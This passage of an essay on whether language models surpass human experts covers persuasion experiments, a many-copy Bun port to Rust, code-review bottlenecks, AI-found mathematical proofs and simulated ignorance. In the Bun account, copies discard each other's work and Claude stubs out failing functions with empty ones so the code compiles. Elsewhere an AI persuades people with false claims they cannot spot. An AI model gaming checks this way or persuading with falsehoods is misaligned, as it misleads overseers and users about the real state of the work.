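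The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In one condition, the researchers matched the AI to the debaters by limiting its replies to about 55 words and delaying them by 92 seconds. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 1.6).

So the models were about as persuasive as a coached champion when limited to human speed, and more persuasive than any champion at their own speed. This comes close to isolating what speed adds to a character of human ability. But the limit made the AI's replies shorter as well as slower, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

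The researchers attribute the AI's persuasive advantage to the volume of information it gave, which is close to, but not the same as, fast recall of many facts. They measured volume by counting checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference between people and AI.

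However, the claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false. Because some of the claims were false, "recall of facts" is too generous a description of what the AI did.

The number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole result either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies fewer than five afterwards. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them, so the debaters presumably did something else better, such as choosing which point to make.

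The format also favoured a fast writer. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may have slowed the human persuaders, and that in-person conversations might go differently. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

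A reader needs about 74 seconds to read 294 words at 238 words a minute. The AI's reply arrived in less than a second. At that speed the reader sets the pace of the conversation, so a faster model would hardly have shortened it.

### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

A developer can also run many copies of the Assistant at once. This advantage is separate from speed, although the 2019 proposal to run imitations fast relied on both. Each conversation uses one copy, so a million copies could hold a million conversations, but no single conversation would be more persuasive.

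The difference between adding speed and adding copies is clearest in jobs whose steps depend on each other. In a long mathematical proof where every step uses the one before, a second copy has nothing to do until the first has finished, whereas doubling the speed of one copy would halve the time. If the job is to translate a thousand separate pages, two copies are about as good as one that is twice as fast.

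*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a job that used both advantages. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and he wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did this in 11 days, in about 50 automated workflows, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. At the busiest times, about 64 copies were working at once. The account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.

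In the workflows, one copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The checkers saw only the code changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Some of the early problems came from the copies getting in each other's way. About two minutes into the full run, one copy ran a command that set aside everyone's unsaved changes, another brought them back, and a third ran a command that discards changes altogether. Sumner had to forbid such commands. A single fast engineer wouldn't have had this problem, because it came from many copies working at once. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors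 with empty ones.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. We can use his figures to estimate how much speed and numbers each contributed. The copies wrote 690 million tokens between them. A single copy that wrote without pause at 91 tokens a second, the rate Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5, would need

- 690,000,000 / 91 ≈ 7.6 million seconds ≈ 88 days

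Three engineers working for a year equal one engineer working for 1,095 days. One copy of Claude would be about 12 times as fast as one engineer. Running many copies made the job another 8 times faster, so together they would be about 100 times as fast as one engineer. This estimate is rough because it depends on Sumner's guess about the engineers and ignores the time a single copy would spend waiting for tests to run.

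The second factor is 8, not 64, even though the job divides well among copies. At full speed, 64 copies could have written all those tokens in about a day and a half. The rest of the 11 days must have gone to work with fewer copies, tests, a disk that sometimes froze for minutes, and Sumner's changes to the workflows.

The port was unusually well suited to a fast mind of ordinary quality. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and tests with more than a million individual checks made success easy to recognise. For nearly every piece, p was well above zero. Designing Bun in the first place would be a harder test, and Sumner's result gives little evidence of how such a mind would do at it.

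### The person who has to read it all

The port added about a million lines of code. Someone who read one line every second, without sleeping, would need nearly 12 days to finish, longer than Claude took to write it. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the tests and on checking that the reviewing copies were catching mistakes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this happened more gradually. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) they merged each month. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

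The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, although the researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Both increases are far smaller than the hundredfold speed-up in Sumner's port, even though AI was writing about 90 percent of the pull requests by the end. Evidently, developers spend most of their effort on work other than typing code, and that work didn't get much faster.

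The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. Automated review covered about 84 percent, up from about 19 percent.

Signs of the same thing appear elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If that finding holds, the extra code also takes slightly more work to review per line.

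A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the size of this limit. If a share r of a job has to happen at human speed and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

- 1 / (r + (1 − r) / k)

If human review takes a fifth of the time a job needs and the Assistant does the rest a hundred times faster, the whole job gets only 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast Assistant would make it only 5 times faster. So most of the Assistant's speed is wasted where a person has to approve every step.

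The company studied by He and colleagues mostly avoided the limit by reviewing less, and there is little evidence so far that this was a mistake. They found that the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and that AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and careful human review is one way people notice them.

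Using more copies of the model to review the work removes the delay, but the copies may all miss the same things. Sumner's port passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that did necessary work was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished program. The copy that translated the code kept the line as it was, and the reviewing copies missed the problem even though they had been told to find something wrong.

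## Does knowing many fields at once lead to findings no specialist could make?

A character that answers each question as the right specialist would can't give a better answer than that specialist. To pass the best-person-per-question standard, it must give some answers that no single author could have given. Knowing many fields might make this possible, because a fact from one field and a fact from another can together settle a question that neither settles alone. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization*, and Cunningham calls it *interpolation*.

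Cunningham's example has three hidden numbers, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which people can observe only in combination. Suppose they are 5, 2 and 1.

- Person A learns that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 8 and w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 4
- Person B learns that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 8 and w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = 6

Somebody then asks for w₁ − w₂ − w₃. A can work out that w₂ is 2 and that the other two numbers add up to 6, but not how they divide it. B can work out that w₃ is 1 and that the other two add up to 7. Neither knows enough to answer. Someone who has read what both of them wrote can add 4 and 6 and subtract 8:

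- (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) + (w₁ + w₂ − w₃) − (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = 2

Neither choosing the better-informed person's answer nor averaging the two answers would give the right result. In Cunningham's model, people start by assuming that each number is probably close to zero. A would therefore divide the 6 evenly and answer 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, while B would divide the 7 evenly and answer 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. B's answer is off by 3, and the average is off by 3.5.

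The task is harder than the notation suggests, because the notation already shows that A and B describe the same three numbers. In practice, a chemist and a doctor may use different words for the same thing, and libraries don't mark which sentences belong together. Cunningham had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. One of his candidates for a superhuman task was writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, but a patient poet who had watched the episode could presumably write one.

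### Fish oil and cold fingers

People have made discoveries by connecting research from separate fields. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Studies of the syndrome reported that patients often have thick blood and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, stick together too easily. Studies of diet reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets of studies didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped patients whose syndrome wasn't caused by another disease.

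Swanson was a specialist in neither subject and did no experiments. But combining the papers gave him only a hypothesis, not an answer as combining the sums does. A plausible treatment can still fail in patients, so someone had to run the trial.

### Two facts from two specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model makes such connections, using the same fictional world as in their work on skill selection. Each simulated specialist knew one cluster of facts and this time wrote only true ones. One specialist might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know which country Galadron Abyss is in. The researchers asked the model questions such as "In which country did Glimmerhold die?", which neither specialist could answer.

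The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 two-step facts that lay within one specialist's knowledge, so the model could learn the format. None of the test questions appeared in training.

A model can get some of these questions right without combining facts. For example, if most places in the fictional world are in the same country, it can guess that country. This kind of shortcut would score 20 percent, and the model scored 34 percent. If it used the shortcut wherever it worked, it answered only about 18 percent of the remaining questions by combining facts, even though it could recall nearly all the individual facts. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised accuracy to 37 percent, but varying the wording of the two-step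 examples made no difference.

Accuracy rose to over 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Once it has written that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, it only has to say which country Galadron Abyss is in, which one of the specialists has already written. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns skill generalization into skill selection, because each sentence is now within somebody's expertise. This is a problem for the human-level premise, since no single author would have written both sentences in the answer.

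Recalling both facts almost perfectly should lead to almost perfect answers, so the model presumably still had trouble picking the right intermediate fact or using it.

Larger models have a similar weakness when they don't write out the steps. In work that Abreu and colleagues review, Press and colleagues found that models often knew two facts but failed questions that combined them, and that larger models did so no less often. Yang and colleagues found that larger models got better at recalling the first fact but not the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew.

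Networks can do both steps internally when the facts are familiar. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But Dallas and Austin are often mentioned together. A discovery like Swanson's depends on obscure facts that appear in different documents, and models are worst at combining facts like these.

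### Why had they discovered so little?

In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised so much of what people know, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

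The experiments on two-step questions suggest part of an answer. Even when a network contains two facts, something has to bring them up together. A user who asks about Raynaud's syndrome gets an answer about Raynaud's syndrome, and hardly anyone would ask about a link to fish oil without already suspecting one.

Cunningham suggests another explanation, based on the Assistant character. Suppose the training text includes many astronomical observations containing a pattern that no scientist has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as a scientist would, and so miss the pattern. If the user instead gives it the unfinished sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model might follow the pattern. A network could then have learned something that the Assistant would deny knowing. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear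 case where a language model outdid people in this way.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern thinks the models lack two things human researchers have. Their weights don't change after training, so they can't learn from what they work out. Gwern compares them to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody in that condition who has produced a major new idea. The models also run only when somebody gives them a task, whereas people get ideas in the shower or in their sleep about problems they weren't consciously working on.

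Gwern proposes a background process to fill this gap. It picks two concepts at random, asks a model to find a connection that isn't obvious, and has a second model judge whether the result is new, coherent and useful. Good ideas go back into the store, so later pairs can include them. The process is expensive because nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, and Gwern guesses it could make using a model up to 20 times as costly.

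The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of concepts, and 100,000 concepts make about 5 billion pairs. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair, at Astra's 54 tokens a second, would need almost 3,000 years, though a million copies could finish in about a day. Judging the pairs is harder to speed up. If the judge let through one pair in a thousand, people would have 5 million ideas to check, and each idea that looked as good as Swanson's would need a separate trial.

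Some readers doubted the puzzle's premise. A forum post about the essay, also titled *LLM Daydreaming*, mentions a claim that a model had solved a step in making a chemical and plausibly explained why the solution worked. Searches and enquiries found no earlier discussion of that step, but this is weak evidence that the solution was new, since people often publish things in places that are hard to search.

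### The Erdős problems

Mathematics gives a better test of the puzzle because people can check a proof without running a trial. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of open problems, and a public website tracks them.

Much of the early progress on these problems came from finding existing work. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to eleven more. The Assistant's breadth of knowledge made these finds possible, but in each case somebody had already solved the problem or part of it.

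New proofs followed. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, got a solution by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about sets that generalise the prime numbers. Price gave no hints, so the ability must have been the model's.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a much more famous question, which Erdős raised in 1946. If you draw n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A ten-by-ten grid has 180 such pairs among its 100 points. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does better, with about

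- n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this happens for every arrangement of points. The model found arrangements where the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. In the simplified proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the amount is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

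The proof connects two distant fields, number theory and the study of arrangements of points. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from an infinite series of ever larger algebraic systems. Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist, but people who study arrangements of points rarely need to know this.

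Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, says that to find the proof, a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős repeatedly said was true, think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number systems, and know the relevant number theory well. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in ten thousand would meet all of them. Only the last condition is about knowledge, and the rest are about how people decide to spend their time, so Bloom credits the model's patience as well as its range of knowledge.

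Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Roughly,

- difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is how long the expert would then take. An expert without the hint could try every possible hint of that length, of which there are 2ᵏ. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, or somewhat more if nobody expects one to exist. Gowers stresses that he is speculating, but he suspects that the whole hint for this proof is fairly short.

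On this measure, speed can replace only a little insight, because each extra bit in a hint doubles the work of searching for it. A character that works a hundred times as fast can search through hints about 7 bits longer in the same time, and a million copies add another 20 bits.

One experiment suggests that a publicly available model could get most of the way to OpenAI's proof with enough rounds of organised searching. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents that worked on the problem, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used this record to choose what to try next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central design as OpenAI's proof. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the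 run.

No specialist had made this discovery, although Noga Alon writes that many excellent researchers had tried. By the best-person-per-question standard, the model therefore did better than anyone. The claim that no specialist *could* have made it is more doubtful, because a geometer and a number theorist who worked together and doubted Erdős's conjecture might well have found the proof.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

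Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems in ways that would be hard to explain away like this.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, show how fast the models were improving. The best score on its hardest tier, made up of research-level problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. But these problems have known answers, so even a perfect score would only match the best person on each question.

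On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, claiming progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so Gowers's reason for relief doesn't apply to most of them. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven.

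It will take years to find out how much of this is right. About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated one argument and undermined two papers that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

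Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean proof and found that they contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

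There is less room for such a mismatch in one of the most striking October results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. Until now, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. The new paper excludes them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

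### Breadth, depth or computation?

The release covers far more than any mathematician could work on. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, and there are many more in algebra, geometry and logic. But a model could produce such a collection without combining fields, by using only logic on one problem and only geometry on the next. To see whether breadth led to a discovery, we have to look at how individual proofs work.

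Some of the model's papers do join separate pieces of knowledge. Its paper on the zeta function presents its main step as making two existing methods compatible. Another paper says that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, a question that involves both number theory and the theory of computation. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If all three results hold up, the model has done something like what Gwern proposed when he suggested feeding new ideas back into the store.

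Knowing many fields is a poor explanation for results in the middle of a single specialty, where the experts already know the relevant literature. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, wept after finding that the release claimed to solve 16 problems he had worked on for years. If those proofs are right, the model outdid one of the world's best specialists in his own field.

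Computation explains less than one might expect, at least for most of the results.

| Results | Computation reported |
|---|---|
| Ten results, summer 2026 | About $2,000 worth of tokens |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours |
| October release, average result | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |

The ten results in the first row, from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, concern problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying the solutions cost about $2,000 in total to find, whereas Willison (2026) takes that figure as the cost of each one. Either amount is small compared with a mathematician's annual salary. Willison also notes that OpenAI didn't say how much it spent on problems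 the model failed to solve.

The figure for the October release, from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, that comes to about 32 hours per published problem. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours would cost between $100 and $1,000. That amount is far too small to cover blindly trying millions of ideas, so the model must have had a fair chance of success on each problem it solved. The zeta result is an exception, because OpenAI says it didn't come from the standard procedure.

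The 88 hours for Navier–Stokes come from Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which adds 17 hours for formalising and checking the proof. If all ten thousand agents (e15) ran the whole time, they did as much work as one agent would do in a century. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. According to Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, they said the company had then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

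A later claim shows how specialist knowledge and a large amount of work can combine. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. The Lean proof is about a million lines long. A committee of five physicists checked that it matched the problem and accepted it on November 10. They said they didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

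Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the programme needed more expert labour, which a fast character that can run in many copies is well suited to supply. But each copy would need roughly Balaban's level of ability, which is very rare.

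Given all this, the strongest systems are probably now superhuman at finding proofs, even allowing for a good number of errors in the October release. Most skills of most assistants may still fall short of that level, as the skills of chat assistants generally did in 2023.

The same systems are worse than many mathematicians at explaining what they have found. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. It is unclear who chose the problems. Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed, and suggest that the model poses problems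 itself. If so, it already does some of what Gwern thought was missing.

### A disputed enzyme

The clearest such claim in biology is harder to judge. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

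If the group is right, Claude may have started from a specialist's unpublished results, so we can't credit the discovery to its breadth. Claude could still have contributed something by connecting those results with work from other fields. To find out how much, somebody would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added, and judge whether another biologist with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so other laboratories have to confirm the chemistry by experiment.

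### Skill that nobody wrote down

A model that finds better proofs than any mathematician may not have learned this by imitating mathematicians. Cunningham doesn't count the superhuman chess and Go programs as imitators, because they learn from whether they won. A computer can judge a proof in a similar way. The two kinds of training have different aims:

- Imitation: make P(what the author wrote next) as high as possible
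- Reinforcement: make the average of R(answer) as high as possible

where R might be 1 if a checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. No author appears in the second aim, so nothing in it ties the result to anyone's ability.

Training on people's judgements falls between these. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, though he doubts that the human writers were trying to meet the same standard. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce, so a model trained to get high ratings can write better than the raters do.

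Skill gained through reinforcement learning isn't evidence about what imitation can achieve. A proof that the model found through trial and error with a checker doesn't count against the human-level premise, just as superhuman chess programs don't. But the Assistant that people use has had both kinds of training, so we shouldn't expect any limit on imitation to limit what it can do.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each kind of training contributed to the October results. A fair test would give the system's base model the same problems and the same amount of computation. The *Stellar Colosseum* run isn't such a test, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has had reinforcement learning too.

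The results show signs of both imitation and reinforcement learning. The theorems about number systems in the unit distance proof and Balaban's techniques in the Yang–Mills proof come from papers that people wrote, so a model could learn them by imitation. Persisting with an approach that most experts would drop is rarer in human text, and reinforcement learning could well encourage it. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem may help to separate the two. Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. If a model solved it anyway, it would be hard to explain the solution as a combination of what people had already written.

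## Can the same model play a person who knows only what one person knows?

A character with one person's abilities should also have that person's gaps. The translator in the invented table scores nine out of ten in Finnish and one in chemistry. If a model writes her answers, the human-level premise predicts about one in chemistry again. If c(f) is again the character's ability in field f, and a(f) is the ability of the person it represents, the prediction is that

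- c(f) − a(f) ≈ 0 for every field f

and a large positive difference in the fields where the person is weak would mean that the character hasn't inherited the person's limits. Researchers can measure this difference directly, because they can give the same test to the character and to real people of the kind it represents.

The earliest examples were encouraging for the premise. For instance, the GPT-3 variant that wrote about Pat gave the wrong physics when the story said Pat hadn't seen the demonstration.

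### Fifteen hundred people who know the melting point of aluminium

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had models fill in the records of imaginary studies. One study's record stated that a participant, such as Ms. Huang, had been asked a general-knowledge question, couldn't look anything up, and had to make her best guess if she was unsure. The model then supplied her answer. The researchers varied the participant's title and surname to create 1,500 simulated participants for each of ten questions. Five of the questions came from an earlier study of 52 real people.

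The human participants' median guess for the melting point of aluminium was 240 degrees Celsius, while the correct figure is 660. When text-davinci-003, a post-trained version of GPT-3, simulated the participants, the median answer was exactly right on all ten questions, and at least half of the simulated participants gave the exact answer to each one. Most gave the correct number of chromosomes in a dog, 78. Aher and colleagues named this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*.

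Averaging over many people can't explain Ms. Huang's answer, which matched the figure in a reference book. The real crowd's median guess was off by 420 degrees, so a model that reproduced it would have been badly wrong too.

The same thing happened when the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to travel to the moon. Her father has told her that the moon is 238,900 miles away, which is plausible enough, but she then divides this by 60 miles an hour and correctly gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

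### Telling the character what it doesn't know

The prompt for Ms. Huang didn't specify what she was ignorant of, which may be why the model didn't make her wrong. In later experiments, the prompt stated the limit. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) interviewed characters from four series of novels at fixed points in their stories. The model was told which moment it was and instructed not to mention anything that happens later. A first-year Harry Potter, for example, shouldn't be able to say who his wife is.

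GPT-4o stayed within the character's knowledge on only 46 percent of questions about events in the character's future, compared with 90 percent of questions about past events at which the character had been present. The first figure may overstate the problem, because many of the questions describe a future event and ask how the character felt about it. The model has to contradict the interviewer to pass, so it fails if it plays along, even if it would never have mentioned the event unprompted.

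Forecasting is a cleaner test, since the question doesn't give away the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, put 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to nine models and told them to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. Events had settled 201 of the questions before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 were settled after all of the training data ended. The researchers scored each forecast by

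- Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the probability that the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the models could set aside what they knew, they would do about equally well on both groups of questions. The instruction removed only 48 percent of the gap in performance between the two groups. It removed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but 33 percent for politics and international affairs, possibly because the training text contains so much about elections and wars.

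To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. So DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 very likely came from having the outcomes in its training data.

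The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. Models trained for long reasoning avoided mentioning forbidden information in 98.8 percent of cases, yet their two scores differed by more than the other models' did, 0.097 against 0.067. A character can leave a fact out of everything it says while its guesses still depend on that fact. Ahn and colleagues' interviews measure only what a character says, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that the character was ignorant in the way a person is.

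### Children who understand everything

Most of these failures involve facts, but characters can also have too much skill. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests, where the text contains the information needed to answer. The comparison group, half of 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, got 68.7 percent right on average. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be correct, averaged between 95.6 and 98.5 percent.

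Hardly any of the simulated children did badly, whereas real classes contain both strong and weak readers. Random guessing averaged only 37.8 percent, but its spread of scores was closer to the real pupils' than any model's was.

A fuller description of the child helps to some extent. The Educational Testing Service has simulated pupils for teachers to practise on, each with a written profile of the pupil's knowledge, misconceptions and reasoning. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 of these practice conversations, containing 3,339 remarks by simulated pupils. It uses the term *competence leakage* for knowledge or problem-solving skill that goes beyond the profile.

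Pupils who knew too much accounted for 67 percent of the violations in lessons on subtraction, 55 percent in a science lesson and 37 percent in lessons on addition. Less often, a pupil noticed their own misconception or learned from the teacher, contrary to their profile. Xu and colleagues chose these conversations because each contained at least one violation, so the figures show what kinds of violations tend to occur but not how often conversations contain them.

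The researchers then repeated the teacher's remarks that had led to leaks. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original subtraction and science pupils, broke the profile 62 percent of the time when it saw a subtraction question alone, and 70 to 90 percent of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers presented it. For science, the rate rose from 22 percent to between 33 and 47 percent. This doesn't quite prove that conversation makes leaks more likely, because the researchers had taken these cases from conversations that produced leaks, and replaying a conversation recreates the conditions of the original failure.

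More capable models mostly leaked less in this experiment, but in the reading tests, the stronger of two Gemini models matched the real pupils less closely. The prompts may explain the difference. A capable model can follow a profile that lists a pupil's mistakes, but "typical 10-year-old" doesn't specify which questions to get wrong. Xu and colleagues also picked cases where GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage compared with the others.

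Teachers notice flaws in simulated students besides wrong knowledge. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which instructors found them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

### Base models as a crowd of voices

All the models in those later experiments had been post-trained, so the results may be weak evidence about what a network learns from human text alone. Aher and colleagues also tried davinci, the largest GPT-3 model without post-training. The table gives the median answers to the five questions that real people had answered. The number in brackets is the interquartile range, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

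| Question | Correct | Real people | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
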